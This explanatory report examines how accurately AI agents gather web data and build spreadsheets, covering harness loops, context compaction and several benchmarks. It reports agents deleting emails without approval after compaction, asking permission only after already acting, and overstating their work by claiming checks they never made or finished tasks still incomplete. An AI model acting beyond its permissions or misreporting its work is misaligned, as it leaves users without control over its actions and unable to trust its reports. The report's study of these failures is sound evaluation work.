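# How reliable are AI agents at data work on the web? Errors, reports of effort and human supervision

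## What does an AI agent do when it is given a data task on the web?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, over many steps, to carry out a request. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes an answer, an agent can open websites, click, run code and fill in a spreadsheet before it answers. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

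Suppose an analyst asks an agent to rank the 50 US states by how fast income per person grew between 2019 and 2024. The agent needs each state's total personal income and population in both years, which makes four figures per state and 200 input cells in all. It then has to calculate 50 growth rates, sort the states and report back. A person with a spreadsheet wouldn't find this hard, but it is long and dull, so the analyst would like to hand it over. People now give agents a great deal of work like this.

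### The products

In late 2026 the analyst could choose among browser agents, desktop agents and spreadsheet add-ins. Browser agents work inside web pages. Claude in Chrome is an extension that clicks, types and fills in forms using the person's logins. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a task close to the 50-state one, in which the agent opens several vendor portals, reads the amount and date on each invoice, and builds a budget spreadsheet. Google's version is auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan before the task starts and can take over at any time.

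Desktop agents can also operate the other programs on a computer. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), has a built-in browser and can click and type in desktop apps. It can work on a project for hours and deliver finished spreadsheets.

Add-ins work inside the workbook. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* says that Copilot edits cells directly, can fetch information from the web, and runs on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's add-in for Excel and Google Sheets has been generally available since May 2026, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude for Excel, but its page for the add-in advises against using it for "audit-critical calculations without verification".

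### The loop and the harness

The model never touches the browser itself. It produces text, and some of that text is a request for an action. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, feeds back the result and manages the model's memory. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* and OpenAI's *Computer use*, both guides for developers, describe nearly the same cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the tools it may use.
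2. The model replies with one or more tool calls, such as "open this address" or "click this link".
3. The harness runs the calls in order and returns the results.
4. The model takes in the results and either makes further calls, which leads back to step 3, or writes its answer to the user.

The transcript of a run contains all its messages, tool calls and results. Anyone who doubts an agent's account of its work can check it against the transcript.

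The run ends when the model stops calling tools. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* treats a reply without a tool call as "task complete" and also stops the run after a maximum number of rounds, ten by default. OpenAI likewise tells developers to limit steps and time. Unless a developer adds a check, this basic loop doesn't compare the finished table with what the analyst asked for, so "complete" means only that the model requested no further actions.

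A model can receive a web page as a screenshot or as text, usually the accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's elements that browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. Anthropic recommends reading the tree first where a page has a usable one, since it often takes up less room than a screenshot and labels each element so that the model can click on it. Both forms can leave things out. A screenshot shows only the part of the page that is in the window. Anthropic's page-reading tool also returns only visible elements unless the model asks for the rest, and developers are supposed to cap its output at 50,000 characters and tell the model about the cap. A table of 50 states may well not fit in one window, so an agent that reads it once, without scrolling or asking for the whole page, might get only Alabama to Missouri.

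Agents often don't need to click through web pages. Developers can give the model a tool that runs scripts, and then a few lines of code can download a file and extract its data. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, a set of 361 computer tasks for testing agents. It found that about 15% of the tasks needed only a command line, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%, particularly in spreadsheet tasks.

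### Why earlier steps can disappear

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two of the models that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* have windows of a million tokens, and an older one has 400,000. Each page the agent opens and each result it gets back takes up part of the window. Performance can also drop well before the window is full. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the decline in how accurately models recall information as the window fills up.

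When the window is nearly full, usually at 90–95%, the harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far. It then discards the old conversation and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *RECAP* (2026), a study of how to train agents to work this way, includes a typical prompt, which instructs the model to write a handoff note for "another agent that will resume the original task", with progress, decisions, constraints, critical data and next steps. The harness in that study kept only the original request, the summary and the most recent step.

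Compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and the model may keep different things from one run to the next. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that in later steps the model no longer sees anything the summary left out. The model has to decide what matters before it knows what it will need. *KVMem* (2026) gives the example of a value in a tool's output that looks unimportant during compaction but turns out to be critical later. In the 50-state task, this might be a footnote the agent read early on, warning that one state's figure is preliminary.

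Compaction does less harm to the work itself than to the rules for doing it. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long programming and research tasks and varied how early the harness compacted the conversation. For the two models with million-token windows, the scores barely changed. The researchers attribute this to the agents' progress being saved in files, which they could read again. But some rules existed only in the conversation. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating, and on average about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

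In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. Before its context was compacted into a summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message that amounted to "continue", it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number to 13, so the missing rule explains much of the problem but not all of it.

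These experiments used code and e-mail, and the inbox agent ran on a fairly small open model. The exact rates may not carry over to web data, but the pattern probably does. Figures already saved in the spreadsheet should survive compaction, but an instruction such as "leave the cell blank if you can't find the number" is more likely to be lost. Keeping such rules outside the summary helps. When Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract the rules and attach them to each summary, over 90% survived, against an average of 17% with ordinary compaction. An agent can also save notes to a file as it works and reread them later. Users may not notice compaction, since products such as Claude for Excel compact long conversations automatically.

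### The 50-state task, stage by stage

An agent can misinterpret the request. For example, "income growth" might or might not be adjusted for inflation, and the agent may simply pick one meaning. Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised by how often working out what an instruction meant was by far the hardest part of a task.

The agent then has to find a source. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, publishes personal income by state, but many other websites have copied its tables. A typical error is to take the figures from a copy, which may be old or rounded.

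Then it has to choose the right release. The agency revises its figures for past years as better data come in, so several numbers for 2019 are in circulation, each official when it came out. An agent that takes 2019 from an old release and 2024 from the newest one will count some of the revision as growth.

When the agent extracts the figures, it can read the wrong row or column, for instance wages instead of total income. It can also miss the part of a table that lies outside the window.

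The agent can also make errors when it enters the figures in the spreadsheet. Many official tables list the District of Columbia between Delaware and Florida. If the agent pastes those 51 rows next to a list of 50 states, Florida gets the District's figure, Georgia gets Florida's, and so on down to Wyoming. Forty-two states then have the wrong figure, even though every number in the column is genuine.

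For the calculation, the agent writes one formula and copies it down 50 rows. With *I* for a state's total income and *P* for its population, the right formula is

growth = (*I*₂₀₂₄ / *P*₂₀₂₄) ÷ (*I*₂₀₁₉ / *P*₂₀₁₉) − 1

If the formula points to the 2024 population in both places, the population cancels out and the column shows growth in total income instead of income per person. States that gained many residents rise in the ranking, and the sheet shows no visible sign of the mistake.

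Finally, the agent reports to the analyst. The typical error in this report is claiming more work than the agent did. For example, the agent may say it checked all 50 states against the source when the transcript shows that it reopened the page for only 12. Google's list of mistakes that auto browse might make includes "Confirming a task is done when it's not".

### Right cells and right tasks

There are two common ways to score such work, and they can give very different impressions. Cell-level accuracy is the share of individual cells that are right. Whole-task accuracy is the share of tasks in which everything required is right. Suppose the analyst runs the 50-state task five times and checks all 200 input cells each time, and suppose that the formulas and the ranking are otherwise in order:

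| Run | Wrong cells (of 200) | Cell-level accuracy | Everything right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 99.5% | No |
| 3 | 2 | 99% | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | Yes |
| 5 | 7 | 96.5% | No |
| All five | 10 of 1,000 | 99% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The same five runs are 99% accurate when scored by cell and 40% accurate when scored by task. Which figure matters depends on the use. A reader looking up one state will nearly always get the right number, but anyone publishing the ranking needs a run with no errors that affect it, and can't tell from the output alone which runs those are.

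That last difficulty comes from the kind of error. Some errors are obvious to both the model and the person. If the agent clicks on a link that no longer exists, the harness returns an error message, skips any later actions the model had planned for that turn, and lets the model plan again. If a formula divides by an empty cell, the spreadsheet displays an error code.

An agent can use a wrong number without any of its actions failing. Suppose a state had 6 million people and a total income of $300 billion in 2019, and 6.5 million people and $390 billion in 2024. Income per person rose from $50,000 to $60,000, or 20%. If the agent takes the 2019 income from an older release that put it at $294 billion, the page loads, the number goes into the cell and the formula runs, but the rise comes out at 22.4%. Both percentages are believable, and the difference could be enough to move the state several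 places up the ranking.

The model may not notice the mistake either. Anthropic warns developers that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results", and suggests telling it to inspect the screen after each step. But that check would only confirm that the page shows $294 billion. The agent's explanation may not reveal the error, since Microsoft cautions that Copilot describes its formulas and findings in fluent language even when the content is inaccurate. To find the mistake, somebody has to repeat part of the task by going back to the source, and has to know which release was the right one.

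## How often do agents collect the right data?

Agents usually succeed at fetching one file or looking up one figure. When they have to fetch a whole set, most attempts contain at least one error or gap. The 50-state task requires a set of 200 figures. The evidence comes from downloads on a single official website and from tables that agents have to fill from many pages.

### The broadband-map study

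The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, ran a test close to what an analyst might ask for. Lovin and Wallsten (2025), in *From Simple to Impossible*, sent agents to the national broadband map, a website where the Federal Communications Commission publishes data on which locations can get which type of internet connection. The agents had four tasks:

- Task A: go to the site, click "Download" and fetch the most recent fibre data for Iowa.
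- Task B: the same, without any mention of the button.
- Task C: download "all the fiber data for Iowa".
- Task D: download the data and work out how many locations in Iowa gained fibre each year between December 2022 and December 2024.

Six models attempted each task 25 times, except that Claude 3.5 did not attempt Task D because Anthropic retired it the day before those runs. The models used a virtual computer with a Chrome browser and received a new screenshot after every action. For the first two tasks, complete success meant downloading the right file once and doing nothing else.

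| Complete success | OpenAI computer-use model | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | Claude 4 | Claude 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 computer-use model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 80% | 4% | 4% | 76% | 72% | 76% | 52% |
| Task B | 44% | 16% | 20% | 84% | 60% | 52% | 46% |
| Task C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task D | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some agents fetched data for the wrong place. Claude 3.5 chose Iowa from a drop-down menu and then tried to scroll down the page without closing the menu, which changed the selection to Louisiana. It made this mistake repeatedly in most of its runs. The few wrong downloads included Iowa's cable data and North Dakota's fibre data.

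A more common error was fetching the same file repeatedly. Claude 3.7 did this in 24 of its 25 runs of Task A, without detecting that it already had the file. This does little harm when the file is small, but it uses extra time and tokens, and an analyst who later combines everything in the download folder could count the same data twice.

In Task C, nearly all the agents that downloaded anything relevant took only the latest release. Gemini was the only model to open the menu of earlier dates, but it didn't download any earlier releases. In Task D, agents most often missed 2023, the only year the prompt covered without naming. Most of the incomplete runs also lacked 2022.

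OpenAI's model sent so many permission requests that the researchers automated the reply. In one run, it sent the request to download the file after it had already clicked the button. This did no harm, but a user relying on such requests to stay in control could not have refused.

No agent did any real analysis. Two models opened a file in a spreadsheet program and got no further, and none tried to write a script. The agents failed at the "all the data" task after around seven minutes, though Lovin and Wallsten could do it by hand in 55 seconds.

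### How much the zeros prove

Lovin and Wallsten conclude that "fundamental capability barriers" remain. Their results show that these agents couldn't do the work with this setup, but several features of the study's design may have made the agents look worse than they were.

Under a more lenient scoring that counts every run that fetched the right file at least once, the averages rise to about 80% for Task A and almost 90% for Task B. In Task D, Claude 4.5 downloaded all three years of data in all 25 runs, but it then looped between the years, fetching files it already had.

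The harness may have caused some of that looping. For Claude and Gemini, it summarized the history after every five responses, whereas harnesses typically wait until the context window is nearly full. If a summary left out a finished download, the agent could easily start it again. The researchers didn't vary the interval, so we don't know how large this effect was. They also stopped every run after 50 steps, which is not many for three downloads and an analysis done by mouse. Gemini's tool supported only web browsing, so it was bound to score zero on Task D.

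The prompt's wording may also matter. "All the fiber data for Iowa" could mean every past release or everything in the current one, and the researchers grant that the prompt could perhaps have been clearer. Their statistical analysis suggests that vague instructions matter little, since they lowered complete success by 8.6 percentage points, which could be chance. But that figure compares Task A with Task B, so it measures only the effect of mentioning the "Download" button. Specifying the years seems to matter far more. Claude 4.5 never fetched a full set of releases when asked for "all" the data, but it always fetched three years of data when the prompt gave a start and an end date. An analyst with the 50-state task should therefore specify the years and the release.

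### What newer models do

Tests of newer models use different tasks, so they can't show directly how the broadband results would look today, but they cover some of the same skills. Clicking on the right thing is now much less of a problem in some settings. *PointerBench* (2026) measures how precisely models point at small targets on a screen. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 98.8% of the spreadsheet items but scored only 63.2% on the text items. Claude Fable 5 had the highest text score of the leading models, at 69.6%.

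An agent's tools also make a large difference. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of agent on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that worked only through a browser completed an average of 54.7% of 100 website-navigation tasks. An agent that could also search the web and read pages as clean text completed 74%, though it cost about twice as much per call. So an agent's tools can account for a good part of what looks like a limit of the model, as they may have in the broadband study.

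Agents still make mistakes fairly often when they look up single figures. *LiveSearch* (2026) tested six models on financial questions that they had to answer from the open web, without professional data services. Scores ranged from 70.9% to 76.7%, with GPT-6 Astra at 74.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 76.2%.

Newer agents can still settle for whatever they see first, much as the older ones took only the latest release. In all 50 of its failures on the hardest shopping tasks in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product, although a better one was listed further down. Unlike official statistics sites, these shops were designed to steer the buyer, but an agent could make the same mistake with a long table spread over many pages.

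### Filling a table from many pages

The best-known test of whether agents can collect a complete set of data is WideSearch, made by the Chinese company ByteDance. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and each requires a complete table. In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues report that people needed 2.3 hours per task on average and consulted more than 44 pages. Each fact is public and easy to check, but the tasks are difficult because they require so many facts.

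WideSearch scores a table by item (a single cell), by row and as a whole. The item and row scores use a measure called F1, which penalises both gaps and surplus entries:

F1 = 2 × right entries ÷ (entries returned + entries required)

Suppose the agent returns 48 rows for the 50-state task, 47 for states and one for the District of Columbia by mistake. Five of the states have one wrong figure each. The item score counts only the figures. Of the 192 returned, 183 are right, and the task requires 200, so the score is 366 ÷ 392, or 93%. Only 42 rows are entirely right, so the row score is 84 ÷ 98, or 86%, and the table as a whole fails.

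When WideSearch appeared in 2025, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3 had the best average success rate for complete tables, at 5.1%. Wong's conference paper, *WideSearch* (2026), reports that several people can reach nearly 100% if they check each other's work and have enough time.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, published the most recent results in *WideSearch* (2026). Its best configuration in August 2026 used GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 84% by item, but completed only 21 of 100 tables. A run took 2.3 minutes and cost 83 cents on average. GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 17 cents. Claude Opus 5 scored only 68.2% by item but completed about 20% of its tables, so the tables it got wrong must have been further from complete than Sol's.

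These figures probably understate what a full agent can do. OpenRouter was comparing search engines, so it gave its models only excerpts from search results, and they could not open pages or run code. However, the questions are public, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers, which would inflate the figures.

*Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate of complete tables, 38.5%, for a system in which one model divides the task among up to ten agents working in parallel. The system first learned how to divide tasks from 20 altered versions of WideSearch questions with their correct answers. Without this step, it completed only 7% of the tables. An analyst with a new kind of request would seldom have 20 solved examples to provide.

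*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean counterpart to WideSearch, tested 20 models on 228 tables with 14,560 cells to fill. Its "item" score measures whether the agent found the right set of rows, so it isn't comparable with the WideSearch item score. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on finding the rows but 74.3% on the cells in them and 53.7% on complete rows, and it completed 19.3% of the tables.

*Sodium* (Hu and Yang, 2026) describes the test most like the 50-state task. It uses 105 tables taken from or modelled on published research in fields such as demographics, economics and climate. The agent gets the address of an official website, the column headings and the row names, so it can't leave out a row and only has to find the values. Even so, the best of six existing agents filled only 46.5% of the cells in an average table and completed about 2% of the tables. The researchers' own agent, which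 ran on the same model, GPT-5, filled 91.1% of the cells in an average table and completed 52.4% of the tables.

| Test and system | Cells | Rows | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch: o3 agent team, 2025 | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| WideSearch: GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 84.0% | – | 21.0% |
| WideSearch: Web2BigTable | 80.1% | 63.5% | 38.5% |
| Ko-WideSearch: GPT-5.5 | 74.3% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
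| SODIUM: best existing agent (AG2) | 46.5% | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| SODIUM: purpose-built agent | 91.1% | 75.8% | 52.4% |

Much of the purpose-built agent's lead comes from reusing sources. Before it searches for a value, it rechecks the page that supplied the cell above or to the left, and it found 72% of all values that way. If the value isn't there, the agent retraces the path that led to the page, and it may also edit a web address, for example by replacing 2024 with 2025. Without this memory of sources, it completed 31.4% of the tables instead of 52.4%, and the cost per cell rose from $0.41 to $1.36. At $0.41 per cell, the 200 figures in the 50-state task would cost about $82.

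Hu and Yang designed both the test and the winning agent, so the test may have favoured their agent. They also used another model to check whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. When they required an exact match, the agent's score for complete tables fell to 23.8%, partly because of harmless differences in format.

### Which cells fail first

Jeong compared types of column for three of the models. Free text failed most often, with 49% of cells right, followed by categories (51%), numbers (55%), names (56%) and dates (58%). The differences are small, and numbers were wrong nearly half the time, so a table that contains only figures is hardly safe. (Two of the three models were weaker than the leading ones, which lowers all these percentages.)

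It seems to matter more whether the value is on the same page as the list of rows. One task asked for the elected head of each Korean province in two elections. The winners and their parties were on the results page, but each winner's age had to come from a biography elsewhere. GPT-5.5's row score was 75.1% when all the values were on one page and 50.8% when they were spread over several. Part of that gap is because all the single-page tables were in the easiest group. For the 50-state task, looking for one official table with both income and population would still make sense.

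Longer tables were no harder than shorter ones. The average row score was about 35% both for tables of 8 to 15 rows and for those with more than 30. Performance fell when tables had more columns, or when each row combined two things, such as a province and an election.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. An automated process built the key, and a native speaker checked only a sample of it. A single wrong cell in the key makes a correct table fail, so the true share of complete tables could be somewhat higher. Differences in spelling or wording had little effect, since accepting equivalent answers raised the row scores by at most 4.9 points.

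### Why more searching doesn't complete the table

More searching helps a little. When OpenRouter raised GPT-5.6 Sol's limit from 1 round of searches to 5 and then 25, its share of complete tables rose from 13% to 18% and then 21%. With a different search engine, the share rose from 13% to 17%, then fell to 16%.

Beyond that, it is hard to find a benefit from more searching. In Jeong's test, the two models that searched most, with 57 and 66 tool calls per table, were among the lowest scorers, while GPT-5.5 made 33. But this compares different models, and weak ones may search more because they are failing. Hu and Yang studied a single agent and found practically no correlation between the number of pages it visited for a cell and whether the value was right.

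*SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how agents track their progress. An ordinary agent has no list of filled and empty cells, so it has to work out what is missing from a long history of searches and pages. As that history grows, it overlooks gaps and repeats searches that have already failed. If more agents are added, several of them can end up doing the same work. The researchers' system keeps a map outside the conversation that marks each cell as missing, filled, uncertain or unreachable, along with a record of failed attempts. It reached an item score of 80.3% on WideSearch. But the map contains only rows that agents have already found, so it doesn't show a gap where they have missed an entire item. An analyst can prevent this for the US states by supplying the list of 50, but not when finding the list is part of the job.

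Agents can also use extra actions without becoming more accurate. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents, some of them small open models, with a search tool that kept returning useless results. Agents that knew their action limit typically answered on the last action allowed, whether the limit was 8 or 16. With the higher limit, they made about twice as many calls to the failing tool but were right no more often.

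Other agents stop too early. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test with long patient-advocacy cases, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 219 runs, about a fifth, reached the limit on actions, so a higher limit couldn't have helped most of the incomplete runs.

In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this kind of mistake "illusory completion", in which an agent treats a question as resolved although some of its conditions are unchecked or even violated. They collected 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions. For each condition, a second model recorded whether the pages the agent had found supported it, contradicted it or did neither. The model also recorded whether the agent's reasoning affirmed the condition, denied it or never mentioned it. They counted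 a final answer as "underverified" if any condition lacked support.

The researchers describe four ways this happens, and each has an equivalent in the 50-state task. For example, a figure might have to be for the right state and year and come from the newest release.

- Bare assertion: the agent states that the figure is from the newest release, but nothing it has read shows this.
- Overlooked refutation: the page says that a later release has replaced it, and the agent uses the figure anyway.
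- Stagnation: the agent repeats similar searches that turn up nothing new, then gives up and answers.
- Premature exit: the agent never looks into which release it is using.

Underverified answers were common even with the most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, which answered 56.7% of the questions correctly and gave underverified answers to 52.1%. Of all its answers, 19.1% were correct but not fully checked. Such an answer does no harm in itself, but skipping checks will produce wrong answers at other times. The tests used mostly open models, so the leading commercial agents may well give fewer underverified answers.

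Ko and colleagues also compared extra searching with a running checklist of which conditions had support. Forcing one agent to search longer cut its underverified answers from 76.3% to 52.9%, but raised its accuracy only from 39.1% to 41.3%. With the checklist, underverified answers fell to 49.8% and accuracy rose to 50.7%, in fewer steps. The extra searching mainly confirmed answers that were already right, whereas the checklist led the agent to consider other candidates. The checklist made little difference for Tongyi DeepResearch, which had special training in long searches.

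### Kinds of input error

None of the three table benchmarks sorts its wrong cells by cause. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), another test of web-searching agents, has labels for incomplete answers and for answers that break a stated condition, such as a $260 item when the user asked for one under $250. Data work needs finer distinctions, because some errors are much easier to see than others:

| Error | Example in the 50-state task | Can a reader see it in the sheet? |
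|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Kansas's income in the row for Arkansas | Rarely |
| Wrong period | A 2023 figure in the 2024 column | Rarely |
| Wrong unit | Inflation-adjusted dollars in one year, current dollars in the other | Only if the difference is large |
| Stale page | A figure that the agency has since revised | No |
| Omitted row | No Wyoming | Yes, by counting the rows |
| Ineligible row added to reach a count | The District of Columbia instead of Wyoming | Only by checking the names |
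| Invented value | A believable population figure without a source | No |

The broadband agents made the first two of these errors when they downloaded North Dakota's data instead of Iowa's or left 2023 out of the comparison. Agents can also mix up units, even on a single official website. Hu and Yang mention that Italy's statistics office publishes household data both in thousands and per 100 households, and an agent that mixes cells from the two will produce a meaningless column.

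An out-of-date page can show a figure that was correct a day earlier. *LiveSearch* includes a question about a Chinese car maker's latest closing share price, and the correct answer for 14 September is wrong on the next two dates tested. State income figures change much less often, but the risk is the same whenever a user asks for the "latest" figure.

In an example from OpenRouter, an agent had to list all the abortion clinics operating in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California. After one round of searching, it listed three of the six, one with the wrong Saturday hours. The table looked complete, so only someone who already knew there were six clinics could have seen that half were missing.

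Rows that don't belong seem to be about as common as missing ones. In the part of Jeong's test that measured this, 85% of the rows GPT-5.5 returned belonged in the table, and it found 86% of the rows that belonged. These figures don't show why it added the incorrect rows. An agent asked for exactly 50 rows might add one that doesn't qualify to reach that number, and the missing row then wouldn't be apparent from the row count.

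Some values that agents don't find on the web may be remembered rather than invented. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports on a study in which leading agents, on established tests, mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had. A remembered figure may be correct. But if an agency keeps revising the statistic, the figure would come from whichever release was in the training data, and the agent might link to a page that now gives a different number.

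## What goes wrong in the spreadsheets that agents build?

An agent that collects all 200 figures for the 50-state task correctly can still spoil the result with one wrong formula. Growth is the change divided by the old value. If the agent divides by the new value instead, a rise from 80 to 100 comes out as 20% rather than 25%. The agent writes the formula once and copies it down the column, so all 50 rows contain the same mistake.

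| Old value | New value | Right: (new − old) / old | Wrong: (new − old) / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 88 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 100 | 25% | 20% |
| 80 | 120 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 80 | 64 | −20% | −25% |

Excel can flag a formula that differs from its neighbours, but here all 50 rows use the same wrong formula. The states also stay in the correct order, because the formula turns a true growth rate of *g* into *g* / (1 + *g*), which rises whenever *g* rises. An analyst who compared the top five with a published ranking would find no difference, and might then publish 50 wrong growth rates. The formula is nearly right for slow growth, but it greatly understates fast growth and exaggerates declines.

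### Short tasks with one right answer

Agents now get most single formulas right. *SpreadsheetBench* (2024), a widely used test, consists of Excel forum questions that other users had already solved, together with the workbooks. In one question, a user wanted a formula that rounds amounts to the nearest $5. In mid-2026, the test's official website (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, *SpreadsheetBench*) listed a top score of 70.48% on all 912 tasks.

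The scores above 90% that companies advertise come from a set of tasks that is easier to grade. In late 2025, the researchers released this subset of 400 expert-reviewed tasks, which leaves out very simple tasks and many ambiguous ones. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports a top score of 94.25% on it. The company, which sells an Excel add-in, argues that 19 of its 30 misses were defensible answers to unclear questions. It proposed 21 corrections, and the researchers accepted four.

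One of the misses that GPT for Work admits to was a missing dollar sign, another way to get a copied formula wrong. When someone copies a formula down, its references move down too, unless a dollar sign fixes them. Suppose the 50 states are in rows 2 to 51, the national total is in cell B52, and the analyst wants each state's share. The first formula, =B2/B52, is correct, but one row down it becomes =B3/B53, which no longer divides by the total. Writing B$52 prevents this. Without the dollar sign, the sheet displays an error code if B53 is empty, but a wrong share if B53 contains some other number.

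Many failures on the test don't recur. In *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, Sigurðarson (2026) reports running the same agent five times on 100 of the tasks, with settings meant to remove randomness. On twelve tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Sigurðarson's company, GRID, sells the spreadsheet engine and so has an interest in good scores, but this finding makes its own score of 91.25% less impressive. An agent that got an analyst's formula right last month may get it wrong today.

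SpreadsheetBench compares the values in certain cells with the correct ones, so it can't detect when an agent reached a right value in a wrong way. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of this, both from Claude's web version. In one, the agent's formula for adding up four quarters of results covered the wrong quarters, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the final answer was still correct. In the other, a simulation with over 1,000 rows, the agent did the calculation outside Excel and pasted in the results. The values were all right, but they were hard-coded numbers instead of formulas, so they wouldn't update if someone later changed an assumption.

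The forum tasks are also small. Yen and colleagues found that correct solutions for complete financial workbooks contained, on average, 33 times as many cells as those for the forum tasks. The forum users had already built their workbooks and needed help with one part, so the agents didn't have to decide what the workbook should contain or how to arrange it.

### Workbooks with many linked sheets

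Scores drop sharply when agents have to work across a large workbook. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) contains 321 tasks that finance professionals built from real company reports. For each task, they took a finished workbook and removed parts of it, planted errors in it or asked for a chart. On average, a workbook has about 12 sheets, and the agent has to change 594 cells.

The researchers tested eight models with the same simple harness. An agent completed a task only if every cell in the workbook matched the experts' version, including the cells it should have left alone. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 112 of the 321 tasks, or 34.89%. GPT-5.2 came second with 26.79%. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much depends on the kind of task:

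| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Cells right, average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 97 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Charts | 24 | – | 62.5% |

For charts, the agent only had to meet more than 70% of the points on a checklist. In financial modelling, it got about 90% of cells right but completed only a third of the workbooks without an error, because the average task required over 1,000 changes.

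Debugging was hardest because the agents weren't told what was wrong or where. The experts planted ten types of error, including double counting, mixed units and missing dollar signs. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the cells affected by wrong plus or minus signs, but only 18% of those affected by formulas that displayed an error code. Although an error code is easy to spot, its cause can be hard to find. The code #REF!, for example, means that a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists. It doesn't show which cell that was, and the cause may lie several sheets away.

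To find out why agents failed, the researchers read a sample of Claude Opus 4.6's unsuccessful runs and defined six categories:

- The agent misunderstood the task.
- It didn't inspect the workbook enough before editing.
- It chose the wrong cells to change.
- It ran out of turns.
- It produced the wrong format or an unusable file.
- Something else went wrong.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then sorted the failed runs by cause. The most common causes were inspecting too little and choosing the wrong cells.

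An error much like the one in the growth formula occurred in a model of Procter & Gamble's finances, where the agent had to calculate the ratio of debt to equity for every period. The row beside it contained a different ratio, which added short-term and long-term borrowing. The agent copied that sum into its own formula, although the experts' version counted only long-term borrowing. This gave 0.459 instead of 0.227 in one cell, and the agent used the same formula for the other periods. Analysts define this ratio in both ways, so both numbers look plausible. The agent should have checked which definition the rest of the workbook used.

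In a spreadsheet model of a bank, the agent did even less checking. It wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but pointed them at the wrong rows. Only 3 of 73 cells were right. It also filled some cells that had to stay empty, which broke formulas that had worked before.

Agents could also find a problem without fixing it. In a 13-sheet model, one agent identified all three cases of double counting but fixed only two, because it wrongly treated the third as a matter of interpretation. Another agent, asked to correct the font colours in a workbook, changed a value from −0.3 to 0.3 instead of changing its colour. A user who asked only for new colours would be unlikely to check the values afterwards.

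Exact matching can reject a different but equally good solution, and the researchers didn't estimate how much the scores vary between runs. The 34.89% is best taken as the level of early 2026, because the models tested are no longer current. At the end of July 2026, Sigurðarson noted that the leaderboard still contained only the researchers' own results, so it had no score for a newer model.

### Building a workbook from scratch

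The best evidence on newer models comes from MBABench-2.0, which appeared in October 2026. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 tasks that required them to design the whole workbook themselves. The agents started with instructions, assumptions, a list of questions and sometimes supporting data. The researchers estimate that the longest task would take an experienced person 33 hours.

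The researchers tested over 20 agents, which combined eight models with four kinds of harness: the companies' own apps, programming tools, Excel add-ins and a harness the researchers built. Each agent received a short style guide, like one a firm might give its employees, and attempted each task once.

The researchers assessed the workbooks against 129 criteria, of which between 105 and 126 applied to any one task. For example, formulas must contain no hard-coded numbers, and a single labelled date must control the whole timeline. The researchers checked 20 of the criteria with fixed rules and used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the rest. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 96.4% of the time. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and could break at most eight criteria, including no more than one of the most important.

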